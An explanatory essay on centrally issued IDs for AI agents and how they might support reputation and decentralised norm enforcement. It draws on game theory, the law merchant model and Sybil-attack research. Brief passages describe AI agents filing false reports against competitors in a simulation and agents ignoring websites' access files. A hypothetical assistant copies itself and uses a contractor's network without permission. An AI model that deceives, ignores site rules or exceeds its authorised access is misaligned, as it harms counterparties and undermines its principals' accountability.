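# Verifiable identity for AI agents: how centrally issued IDs could support reputation and decentralised norm enforcement

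## The proposal: central IDs, decentralised enforcement

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction, using tools such as email, payments or code. Several researchers and governments have proposed that such agents carry an ID that anyone could check before dealing with them. In one version of the proposal, a central body issues the IDs, and other agents, firms and people use them to look up an agent and turn it away if it has no ID or a bad history. If enough of them do so, cheating is no longer worthwhile, and norms of honest dealing hold up without a central enforcer.

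This was not very pressing with chatbots. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a chatbot deals only with its user, whereas an agent deals directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can also work from instructions that leave out many details. People can therefore send agents to do business with strangers, who may well be agents too.

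### A deposit for an unknown seller

Suppose a small furniture maker has an AI agent that buys its materials. The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for. The agent finds oak offered well below the usual price and starts negotiating with the seller's agent. Each agent is now the other's counterparty, meaning whoever an agent deals with, whether another agent, a website, a firm or a person. The seller's agent agrees to ship $10,000 worth of oak and asks for a $2,000 deposit first.

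The purchasing agent cannot tell whose agent this is, because anyone can copy a company's name and logo into a message. The problem hardly arises inside a single company's systems, where most agents still work, but firms want their agents to operate on the open web. Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that there is no shared way to prove there who owns an agent or who is responsible for what it does.

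The purchasing agent also cannot tell whether this seller has cheated before or has a long record of delivering orders. Traces of earlier dealings may exist, but they are scattered. A marketplace that catches an agent cheating can cancel its access token, a string of characters that lets a program use a service, but the agent can then move to another marketplace. Each token belongs to a single service, so it cannot link what an agent does with different counterparties. Chan and colleagues add that the tokens do not cover dealings between two agents.

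If the oak never arrives, the furniture maker does not know whom to pursue. An AI agent is not a legal entity, so the firm cannot sue it and has to find the person or company behind it. Even then the law gives little help. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agent identity, found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Under the review's interpretation, the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds what its principal authorised.

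Some purchases are less risky. If the seller were offering software, the purchasing agent could run the code and reject it if it failed. With a deposit, the agent pays before there is anything to inspect.

### What an agent ID adds

An agent ID is an identifier that others can check and use to attach information to the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. With an agent ID, the furniture maker could ask about this seller's agent specifically.

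User accounts, passwords and model names cannot serve as these IDs. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's only within a single service. The seller may have a spotless account on some marketplace, but the purchasing agent cannot use that record when it meets the seller elsewhere. A visitor proves that it knows a password by handing it over, so nobody would want to show the same password to every stranger. The name of the underlying model doesn't work either, because honest and crooked agents can run on the same model, and an attacker can put any model name into a message.

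Proof that someone is human serves a different purpose. "Proof of personhood" techniques establish that a user is a unique human without revealing which one, but they don't identify AI systems. CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep machines out, detect a machine without establishing which one it is. Chan and colleagues suggest that a website could combine CAPTCHAs with IDs by letting an agent skip the test if it presents an ID.

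A digital signature is the usual way to stop the seller from typing in somebody else's ID. It uses two long numbers, called keys, that are mathematically linked. The owner keeps one key secret and publishes the other. To sign a message, the owner's software combines the message with the secret key to produce a short code, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code fits the message. If someone alters the message on the way, say by changing the bank account for the deposit, the check fails. Without the secret key, producing a code that passes would take impractically long. The owner never has to send the secret key to anyone, unlike a password.

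The purchasing agent still has to know whose public key it is looking at. The issuer, the body that grants agent IDs and can withdraw them, signs a statement that the key belongs to a particular agent, which acts for a particular company. This signed statement is called a credential. It lets the buyer rely on one issuer instead of taking a thousand sellers at their word. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs all the requests it sends over the web, so that the receiving service can tell it from an impostor, according to the companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

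According to *AI Identity*, a credential can verify what an agent is but does not guarantee what it will do. To get some idea of how the agent will behave, the buyer has to look at what it has done so far.

### Norms without a police force

A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, such as joining a queue at the back. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm, such as glaring at a queue-jumper. Enforcement is decentralised when many parties each decide separately to impose sanctions. For example, if a builder takes deposits and does not turn up, neighbours warn one another and hire someone else, and the builder runs out of work without any court ruling. In the oak example, the norm is that a seller ships the goods or returns the buyer's deposit, and the sanction is refusing to deal with a seller who does neither.

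The neighbours can do this because they know which builder they are talking about. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course unit from an organisation that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, proposes agent IDs to give agents the same advantage. The unit begins with centralised remedies, such as formal contracts or a mediator that acts for the common good. These require somebody to control the environment in which the agents meet. Often nobody does, and whoever does may not want to promote cooperation. Norms that a group enforces itself avoid this problem. The unit describes sanctioning as a kind of crowd-sourced punishment, in which agents can punish a cheat even if they were not the ones harmed.

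Agent IDs combine the two approaches. A central body, such as a government, could issue the IDs. This would make reputation systems and norm enforcement "more tractable", because agents could avoid others that lack a verifiable ID or have a history of bad behaviour. The central body only has to make sure that the next buyer can recognise the seller. It doesn't have to judge the dispute over the oak or punish the seller.

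In the short talk *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Chan gives the intuition for why refusing to deal with an agent would work as a sanction. To scam someone, an agent has to reach the victim and get money moved. If everyone refuses to deal with it, it has no effect on the world. Chan offers this as a backup for agents whose training has failed to make them behave, and calls it an open question how anyone would enforce the use of IDs.

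The web offers a precedent for one part of the plan, turning away agents that have no ID. Websites carry certificates that authenticate their domain, and browsers warn users away from sites without a valid one. Chan and colleagues note that this became normal without centralised enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines pushed for it. The precedent gives much less support to the idea that agents will look up each other's past and judge it, because a certificate confirms only which site a user has reached, and a dishonest shop can have one.

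The same paper is also more cautious than the course. It recommends limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and suggests that services slow down agents without an ID but still let them in. A purchasing agent that refuses every seller without an ID goes much further, and would shut out honest sellers who had not registered.

### The argument as five claims

For the purchasing agent's refusal to help keep sellers honest, five things have to be true:

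1. An issuer can tie an ID to the right thing.
2. The holder cannot cheaply replace it.
3. Others can attach a truthful history to it.
4. Counterparties will act on that history.
5. Their acting on it selects better agents or deters bad conduct.

The oak seller's record must be attached to something, and each option has a drawback. If it is attached to the model behind the agent, a bad record counts against every honest seller that uses the same model. If it is attached to the session that negotiated this deal, it becomes worthless once the session closes, which may be tonight. *AI Identity* lists three properties of agents that make this difficult: anyone who holds a model can copy it and run many copies at once, the same model can respond differently to the same input, and agents by default keep no memory between sessions. The company behind the agent seems a more stable choice, but then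 the ID exposes the principal as much as the agent. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents in the first place and what identifying them means for the people they act for.

A bad record hurts a seller only if the seller can't abandon it. If the seller can keep the $2,000, drop the ID and register again for $5, buyers who deal with the new ID won't see the old record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a study of reputation in markets of AI agents, describes the agent's choice as a trade-off between the future earnings from a good record and the immediate gain from cheating. The issuer doesn't necessarily need to know everyone's real name, because exclusion, legal liability and a high cost of re-entry can hold an agent to one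 identity to some degree, even where real-world identification is imperfect.

The record is also only as reliable as the reports that go into it. In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents could report one another for breaking norms. Agents set up as bad actors broke the norms and also filed false reports to get competitors removed. An honest timber merchant could lose its reputation this way. Praise is just as easy to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a registry on public blockchains where agents hold identities and collect feedback, and found that a single feedback record was enough to fabricate a reputation. This cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain, which is too little to deter someone who is after a $2,000 deposit.

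Even an accurate record has no effect unless somebody reads it. Chan and colleagues concede that people may ignore IDs as they ignore other warning signs online, and it remains unclear what information would justify turning an agent away. Software could do the checking, as browsers do, but sellers have little reason to carry an ID that few buyers recognise. A purchasing agent has considerable reason to check whether a seller delivers, since its principal's money is at risk. It probably has less reason to refuse a seller that has always delivered but, say, floods discussion boards with spam. The furniture maker would lose a cheap batch of oak, and the benefit would go mostly to strangers.

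If buyers do refuse, sellers whose agents cheat lose orders and drop out. This selection works even if no agent understands or fears the consequences. Chan and colleagues hope for a race to the top, in which developers build agents with certifiably good properties because counterparties prefer to deal with them. Deterrence, by contrast, works only if the seller or the seller's agent foresees losing future orders worth more than $2,000 and ships the oak for that reason. It won't work on a seller who never planned to be in business next month.

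All five claims have to hold, at least roughly, for reputation to protect buyers. For example, a perfect registry doesn't help them if the praise in it is forged. IDs might still be worth having if some of the claims fail. The companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives them three functions: counterparties can verify whom they are dealing with, investigators can attribute actions afterwards, and someone can step in when an agent malfunctions or causes harm. None of these depends on reputation. A furniture maker, for instance, benefits from knowing whom to sue even if no other buyer hears of the case.

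### How far practice has come

In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) judged that it was too early to tell whether frameworks for agent identity, then at an early stage, would work at scale. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added only that some developers were working towards protocols for identifying and verifying agents. By August, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from many countries, found the strongest convergence on attributing actions through agent-specific credentials. Some popular agents ignore the files in which websites state what automated visitors may do. Methods for detecting and remedying harm were less mature. Governments have begun to make plans, and in September the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI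 Governance*, a memo that grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, listed standardised agent IDs and registries first among five areas for action. ERC-8004 already combines a registry with a reputation system, but most of its entries are placeholders with no working agent behind them.

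## Why enforcement among strangers needs lasting identities

Once the oak seller has the $2,000 deposit, the prospect of losing later business may be all that keeps it honest. Economists analyse such choices with repeated games, simplified models in which participants face the same decision each round and receive a payoff. Even a small repeated game is enough to work out how widely news of cheating must spread before honesty is more profitable, and how quickly that protection disappears once a cheat can return under another name.

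### When honesty pays

Suppose the seller does one deal per round, each time with a different buyer. If both sides are honest, each earns R = 3 (the reward for honesty). A seller that cheats an honest buyer earns T = 5 (the temptation). Once other buyers find out, the seller earns only P = 1 (the punishment) in every later round, because nobody trusts it with a deposit and it can sell only to the few buyers who pay on delivery. If there were only one round, the seller would earn more by cheating.

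The cheated buyer can't retaliate, since the seller won't meet that buyer again, so punishment depends on other buyers hearing about the cheating. Let q be the chance that they do. Let δ (delta), between 0 and 1, be the weight the seller gives to the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes a round later. The discount may reflect impatience, or a 10% chance each round that the seller goes out of business.

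Cheating gains the seller T − R = 2 straight away. If word gets out, it loses R − P = 2 in every later round. The weights on all those rounds, δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when δ = 0.9. Exposure therefore costs 18, and the expected cost of cheating is 18q. Honesty pays if

T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

With these numbers, 2 ≤ 18q, so q must be at least 1/9. A seller that gets away with cheating faces the same trade-off in the next round, so if cheating once isn't worth the risk, cheating repeatedly isn't either.

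The required 11% chance of exposure depends heavily on the assumptions. At δ = 0.5, exposure has to be certain to deter the seller, and below that no record is enough. Large orders also make deterrence harder. If cheating on one earned the seller 21 instead of 5, even certain exposure would be only just enough to deter it.

The calculation also assumes that word of cheating reaches all later buyers at once. Suppose instead that each buyer separately has a chance q of knowing, perhaps because only some of them check. A seller with a bad record then has nothing more to lose by cheating, so it keeps cheating the buyers who don't know. It earns 5 from them and 1 from the rest, while an honest seller earns a steady 3. Honesty is then worthwhile only if q ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)). At δ = 0.9 that threshold is 5/9, five times the earlier figure.

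| Weight on the next round (δ) | Chance of exposure needed if all later buyers then know | Chance needed if each later buyer finds out separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 51% |

When buyers share one record, a patient seller has to worry about even a small risk of exposure. If records are scattered, the seller can keep profiting from buyers who don't know its history, however patient it is, unless more than half of its buyers do know.

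Biologists have a similar condition for indirect reciprocity, in which someone helps a stranger and is later helped by a third party who has heard about it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) restates Nowak and Sigmund's version: cooperation can last if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's reputation, c is what the helper loses by helping, and b is what the recipient gains. If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, people have to know the other's reputation in more than a fifth of their encounters.

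The condition comes from comparing a cooperator with a free rider. A cooperator receives help worth b and gives up c to help others. A free rider gives up nothing and still receives b in the share 1 − q of encounters where the other party doesn't know its reputation. The cooperator does better if b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. The oak seller gives up 2 by being honest (the difference between 5 and 3), and a buyer's trust is worth 4 (the difference between 5 and 1), so c/b is one half. The last column of the table approaches this value as δ gets close to 1. The biological version doesn't require anyone to look ahead, because behaviour that earns more becomes more common. Whether AI agents respond to either kind of pressure is a separate question.

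### Getting by without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience. The deterrent is contagion. Anyone who is cheated starts cheating everyone they deal with afterwards, and their victims do the same, until the cheating spreads through the community and reaches the person who started it. If that prospect is bad enough to deter everyone from cheating first, the community can sustain cooperation without IDs.

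This would be a terrible way to run a market, because everyone suffers for what one member did, and a payment that fails because of a typing error could make cooperation collapse. According to *Lecture 16* (2023), a set of lecture notes from Northwestern University, Ellison later showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in this way even if they occasionally make mistakes. But Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, point out that this holds only if mistakes are so rare that the whole population makes hardly any. Once the population is large enough to produce at least one mistake per round, cooperation breaks down. A market with millions of AI agents would surely be that large.

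Kandori also found that a little more information lets a community sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. It is enough for each member to carry a label that changes systematically with the member's conduct. An agent ID with a status attached would be such a label, but somebody would have to keep the status up to date.

### A record-keeper without police

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives that job to a judge. They based their model on the law merchant, a commercial code that, in their account, medieval European traders developed and private judges administered. The judges had little power over a merchant who had already gone home to a distant town.

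At one extreme, all traders know how the others have behaved, and boycotts can keep trade honest even when no particular pair meets often. Traders who weren't cheated join the boycott because the others would punish them if they didn't. At the other extreme, traders know nothing about one another and never meet the same partner twice, so they cheat at every opportunity. Long-distance merchants couldn't follow every deal in Europe, so without help they would have been close to the second extreme.

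The model's judge keeps records and hears complaints, but cannot arrest anyone or seize their goods. Each deal goes through the same steps:

1. Query: before the deal, each trader can pay the judge a fee Q to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. Trade: the two deal with each other, honestly or not.
3. Appeal: a victim of cheating can complain to the judge, at a cost C, but only after having made a query.
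4. Judgment: if the complaint is justified, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. Payment: the cheat pays or refuses.
6. Record: if the cheat refuses, the judge adds the unpaid judgment to a permanent record.

In equilibrium, traders deal honestly with anyone who has made a query and has a clean record, and refuse to trade with everyone else. A trader who cheats pays the damages voluntarily, because no one would trade with a cheat who left a judgment unpaid. Victims bother to complain because they expect to collect damages.

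Checking a stranger's record helps the whole community by making cheating unprofitable, but the person who checks bears the cost, so each trader would prefer to leave it to the others. The model's rule about queries solves this problem. A trader who skips the query loses the right to complain, and the trading partner, who knows this, has an incentive to cheat them, so traders check for their own protection. A registry of AI agents could copy this rule by accepting complaints only from buyers who looked the seller up first.

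The damages must fall within a certain range. If they are too low, a cheat still profits after paying them, or the victim won't think it worth complaining. If they are too high, the cheat will refuse to pay and give up trading. Milgrom and colleagues show that this range can exist even in quite hostile conditions. In one of their examples, cheating earns seven times as much as an honest deal, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. Honest trade still survives at δ = 0.9. If an honest deal earns 1, a trader in good standing can expect future profits worth (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, which equals the extra profit from cheating.

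The oak market has a much wider margin. An honest deal there earns the seller 2 more than they could make if nobody trusted them. If each lookup costs k and complaining isn't too expensive, honest trade holds as long as (2 − k) × 9 ≥ 2. A lookup could therefore cost almost 1.8 before honest trade failed, though at that price the traders would spend nearly everything they gain from dealing with one another on lookups.

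The system's cost is that every trader pays Q in every deal, even when nobody meant to cheat. In the model's equilibrium, traders spend nothing on complaints or damages, because the threat of them is enough to deter cheating. A real judge would still have cases to hear, because honest merchants also have disputes.

The fee gives traders a much simpler way to find out about one another. In a community of 1,000 traders, keeping everyone informed about everyone else would take 999,000 separate files. A trader who asked around instead would first have to find out whom the other had dealt with, then track those people down. Milgrom and colleagues note that traders need to know several rounds of a partner's history, so asking about one earlier deal wouldn't be enough. With a judge, a trader asks in one place and gets a yes or no answer. In this sense, a central record makes enforcement "more tractable",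 as the Cooperative AI Foundation puts it. The economists argue that any system that relies on boycotts must use some resources to tell traders whom to boycott, though they don't prove that their judge is the cheapest arrangement possible.

The judge also decides what counts as cheating. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, building on later work by Hadfield and Weingast, argues that decentralised punishment only works if people classify behaviour the same way and so punish the same things. If half the buyers regard a week's delay as fraud and the other half don't mind it, sellers can't tell which conduct will lose them business.

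All this assumes an honest judge. The paper also considers a judge who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Traders can refuse if they expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again. They then skip the deal, and the judge only loses a fee. It is harder to stop a trader with a real unpaid judgment from bribing the judge to hide it, and the paper leaves that problem open.

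The history behind the model is disputed. Its main inspiration was the Champagne fairs, major trade fairs of the 12th and 13th centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a December 2025 review, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. Even the 1990 paper describes fairs that controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that a record-keeper can manage without coercion. The mathematical result doesn't depend on the fairs, but it shows only what self-interested traders would do under the model's assumptions.

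Milgrom and colleagues also explain why states eventually took over enforcement. A state that can seize a cheat's property doesn't need every trader to pay for a lookup before every deal. So a reputation system may not be worth its cost where buyers can pursue the seller in court. It is more useful when the seller is abroad, or when nobody can find out who is behind the seller's agent.

### Coming back under a new name

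The merchants in this model cannot change their names, but online sellers often can. Swapping an identity with a bad record for a fresh one is called whitewashing, and the textbook chapter *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* lists it among the main strategic threats to reputation systems.

Suppose the oak seller can buy a new ID for a fee F, and buyers treat the new ID as well as any other. If word gets out about a cheat, the seller pays F in the next round and carries on. Cheating is unprofitable only if

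δqF ≥ T − R

At δ = 0.9, F has to be about 2.2 if exposure is certain and 4.4 if the chance of exposure is one half. If one unit is $1,000, cheating brings in an extra $2,000, and a new ID has to cost about $2,200 or $4,400. A $5 registration fee leaves buyers with practically no protection, however accurate the records are.

The fee for a new ID has to be higher when cheating is detected less often, and at q = 1/9 it reaches 20. Raising it further adds no deterrence, because a seller with a permanently bad reputation also loses 20, counted from the next round. At that fee, a cheat does just as well by keeping the old ID. An ID that can't be replaced therefore deters cheating as strongly as exclusion can, and making IDs cheap to replace removes nearly all of that deterrence.

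If buyers distrust newcomers, a cheat who starts again loses income even when the new ID is free. Suppose newcomers earn 1 instead of 3 in each of their first few rounds. If cheating is always exposed, one such round is not quite enough to deter it, because the cheat gains 2 and loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Two rounds are enough, or three if only half of all cheating is exposed.

But honest newcomers have to go through the same thing. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues and give examples from the early web. On eBay, sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, while veteran buyers got theirs immediately. Among people trading cards for the game Magic, those without an established reputation had to send their card first and risk getting nothing back.

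Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid this. In their model, some participants leave each round, an equal number arrive, and anyone can change names for free, so a returning cheat looks like a real newcomer. If names were fixed, participants could trust newcomers at once and cooperate fully, apart from mistakes. With free name changes, they could in theory get the same result by all threatening to stop cooperating for good after anyone cheats once. But then a single mistake, or one participant who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than requiring dues from newcomers.

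They also calculated that if full cooperation earns each participant 1 per round, and a share a of participants leaves each round, average earnings fall to 1 − a/(2 − a). The community loses about 5% of its potential earnings with 10% turnover, and about 11% with 20%. When turnover is low, each participant loses roughly half the profit of one honest deal over their whole time in the market.

That loss is small, but the model assumes newcomers have to join, while real ones can go elsewhere. Friedman and Resnick recount a newspaper report about an online support group for parents of premature babies, which discovered that a girl had been deceiving it for months. The parents agreed to have a coordinator verify that members had premature babies, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off. The loss also grows with turnover. If AI agents took a new ID for every task, almost all of them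 would be newcomers at any given time.

### One identity for life

As a remedy, Friedman and Resnick propose an optional "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, with a trusted intermediary issuing at most one per person for each arena, such as an auction site. People can still take part under ordinary names, but others treat those names with suspicion. Someone who uses the lifetime identifier has in effect promised not to come back as somebody else, so others can trust such a newcomer straight away, and full cooperation becomes possible again.

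The intermediary doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. An envelope and carbon paper can illustrate how this works. Alice writes her new identifier on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. Alice then takes out the sheet and can show that the intermediary approved her identifier without seeing it. Software can do the same with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. The intermediary might still guess which identifier is Alice's if it appears soon after her request, so she should wait a random length of time before using it.

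How broad an arena should be is a matter of judgement. One identifier for the whole internet would make people most accountable, because a bad record would follow them everywhere, but it would also connect what somebody writes in an Alcoholics Anonymous group with everything else they do online. The authors expect arenas to be narrower where people care more about anonymity.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a very similar system for proving that an internet user is human. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and the person appears under a different pseudonym at each service. A service can permanently ban a rule-breaker without learning who they are, but other services don't find out because they can't link the pseudonyms. This suits a forum that wants to keep spammers out, but it would be a serious drawback for the furniture maker, who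 wants to know how the seller treated buyers on other marketplaces.

### Many names at once

A seller can also pose as several different parties at once, which is called a Sybil attack. With 50 IDs, it can give one of them glowing references from the other 49.

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, explained why such attacks are so hard to prevent. He considered networks in which computers store copies of one another's files. Keeping several copies on different machines protects a file only if the machines are in fact different. Without a trusted authority, a computer can check this itself or rely on reports from computers it has already accepted.

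A member of the network can check for itself that newcomers are separate machines by setting each one a task that takes up most of a machine's capacity, such as a hard puzzle with a time limit. But a machine with 1,000 times the capacity of the weakest one the network is meant to admit can pass as 1,000 machines. If the tests don't all happen at once, even an ordinary machine can pass as any number of machines by doing one test after another.

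Relying on references from existing members is no safer. If a newcomer needs ten references, an attacker with ten accepted identities can vouch for as many more as it likes. Even a weak machine can get many identities accepted if members test newcomers at different times, because it can collect references for one identity from ten members and then for another from the next ten. A network with 1,000 honest members would admit 100 fake identities this way.

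Douceur concludes that a large network without a central authority can keep Sybils out only under conditions it could never meet in practice. All machines would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every newcomer at the same time. His term "central authority" covers any single source of identities that everyone accepts, even if nobody thinks of it as an authority. For example, some systems identify a machine by its internet address and so depend on whoever assigns the addresses.

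An authority still has to make sure that each party gets only one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no method for doing this. In practice it takes a manual or in-person check, which can be expensive and slow. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### Reputation from the buyer's point of view

An important class of reputation scores cannot protect a market against fake identities. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, call a reputation function symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of dealings and ratings, and not on which participant is which. An average star rating that counts every reviewer equally is an example. They proved that no useful symmetric function is immune to Sybil attacks, in which one participant uses fake identities to improve its reputation.

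An attacker can use fake IDs to build a complete replica of the market, with the same pattern of deals and praise. A symmetric function cannot distinguish the replica from the original, so it gives the fake counterpart of the most respected seller the same score as the real one.

Cheng and Friedman also found that scores can resist Sybils if each evaluator calculates them from its own position in the network, starting with the parties it has dealt with itself. One such method treats trust like water in pipes, where the width of each pipe reflects how much honest business two parties have done. The furniture maker's trust in a seller is the largest amount of water that could flow from one to the other. Suppose the furniture maker has done a lot of business with a sawmill, and the oak seller's only real link to the rest of the market is $3,000 of honest business with that sawmill. The seller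 can invent a thousand IDs and enormous deals between them, but all the water still has to pass through the $3,000 pipe, so none of the fakes can score higher than the seller could on its own.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out a gap in this protection. No single fake can score more than the seller, but a thousand fakes can each score as much. If $3,000 worth of trust is enough to get a $2,000 deposit, the seller may be able to collect many deposits. The attacker's gains can then grow without limit relative to the honest work it put in. Stannat and colleagues derive stricter requirements that rule this out, but assume that participants report their dealings honestly.

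Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, offers further evidence that good design can achieve a lot by proposing a system that is provably correct under extremely pessimistic assumptions. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, are less hopeful. They conjecture that no reputation system can be generalisable, trustless and Sybil-resistant all at once, so they aim only to limit the damage that Sybils do.

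A central issuer is therefore helpful but not necessary. Calculating reputation from the buyer's own position works best within a network of existing business relationships and helps much less with a complete stranger. If no chain of honest deals connects the furniture maker to the oak seller, the seller scores zero, whether it is fraudulent or a good sawmill that opened last week. An issuer that limits each principal to one identity lets the buyer trust such a newcomer a little.

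### Fees, bonds and limits

An issuer can make identities last by charging for them, by taking a deposit that the holder loses for misbehaving, or by limiting how many each principal can have.

Fees are the simplest option, because nobody has to find out who the applicant is or judge what it did. But honest participants also have to pay, and some will stay away. Friedman and Resnick show that differences in wealth make this worse. If losing a dollar hurts a rich participant a hundredth as much as a poor one, a fee high enough to deter the rich one is more than the poor one can afford. A fee also does little to deter a seller who wants to do only one deal. It can pay 2.2 for an ID, cheat for 5 and leave with 2.8, which is still more than the 1 it could earn without anyone's trust.

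A bond of the same size works better against this seller. If the seller delivers the oak, it earns 3 and gets its 2.2 back. If it cheats and loses the bond, it ends up with 2.8. Honest sellers give up only the use of their money for a while, though that can still burden a small firm. But somebody has to decide whether the seller cheated before returning the bond. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees for this reason, since people on the internet often distrusted such authorities.

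Limiting how many IDs each principal can have places little burden on honest sellers and lets buyers trust newcomers sooner. A cheat can't pay for a new ID, so it risks all its future business instead of a fee. With q at 1/9, a fee would have to be 20 to deter as much. But the issuer has to recognise a principal that applies twice. People can borrow someone else's identity, and a limit per company depends on how hard it is to found another company. Having several issuers also loosens the limit, since a principal could get an ID from each. Adler and colleagues accept this for personhood credentials because the total stays limited and no single issuer holds all the power.

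A limit of one ID per principal would often be too strict for AI agents. The furniture maker may want one agent to buy timber and another to answer customers. Each agent could have its own ID, as long as a bad record on one also counted against the other. Even linked records wouldn't deter a seller that plans to cheat once and never trade again, so a buyer might still ask for a bond before paying a large deposit.

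## What an agent ID identifies

Linking a seller's IDs, or limiting how many it holds, requires deciding where one agent ends and another begins. People are easy to count because each has one body. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and uses small, cheap agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI visits, because something in this chain used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection. The paper's question is how many AI actors there are in this story, and the answer determines who gets the blame.

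### Five places to put a complaint

If the furniture maker pays its $2,000 deposit and no oak arrives, it could file a complaint against the model, the instance, the lasting agent, the principal or a legal entity created for the agent.

The model is the trained network behind the seller's agent, in practice a large file of numbers. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, can identify it. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) classes the hash as only a partial identifier, because all agents that start from the same release share it. A complaint against the model would therefore fall mostly on its developer and unrelated sellers who use it, which is fair only if the model itself tends to promise stock that doesn't exist.

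An instance is a single running use of an AI system, such as the session in which the two agents negotiated. A complaint against an instance would identify exactly which use it concerned, but would have consequences for almost nobody once the session closed.

The lasting deployed agent, which the seller would call "our sales agent", consists of the instructions, memory, tools and keys that stay in place between sessions. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) argues that such an agent can survive a change of model if its memory and its authority to act carry over. A complaint about the agent would still be attached to it when it dealt with its next customer, and would hurt the seller as long as replacing the agent was costly.

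A complaint against the principal, here the timber company, reaches someone with money and a reason to care. It also counts against the company's other agents, including any that have dealt honestly for years. That seems fair for a firm with two agents, but when a bank has 50,000, one complaint is weak evidence about the agent a customer happens to meet.

Finally, the seller could set up a separate legal entity for the agent, to hold its money and sign its contracts. Arbel and colleagues propose a special type of entity, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. A complaint would cost the owners some or all of their investment, and the agents would lose funds they need to operate.

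Philosophers have not agreed on what a user is talking to in a chat either. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, not the model or the hardware. But *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that when a service switches models halfway through a conversation, the user is then dealing with a new individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six ways of drawing the boundary. The furniture maker can do without an answer, but it needs a unit whose past conduct helps predict its future conduct, and somebody who loses out when the record is bad.

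### The first detailed proposal

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues assign IDs to instances, defining an instance as a user together with a history of interaction. One continuous chat session is therefore an instance. If the user asks for a different answer and continues from there, that creates a second instance, because the two branches no longer affect each other. They chose instances because of this independence. If an attacker slips a malicious instruction into a session, it can change what the agent does later in that session, but it doesn't affect another customer's session unless the two interact or share something, such as a bank account.

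Their ID has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, half of which is the same for every instance of a system. The attributes are any information that might help others decide how to deal with the instance:

- its behaviour, such as earlier incidents
- its properties, such as test results
- its context, such as the instructions it runs under
- its relationships, such as which instance created it

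Some attributes linked to an agent ID concern only one instance, and others apply to every instance of the system. Similarly, a Boeing 747's tail number can lead to information about that particular aircraft and about all 747s. The serial number on a consumer product lets the manufacturer recall a faulty batch and helps establish who is liable for a single item.

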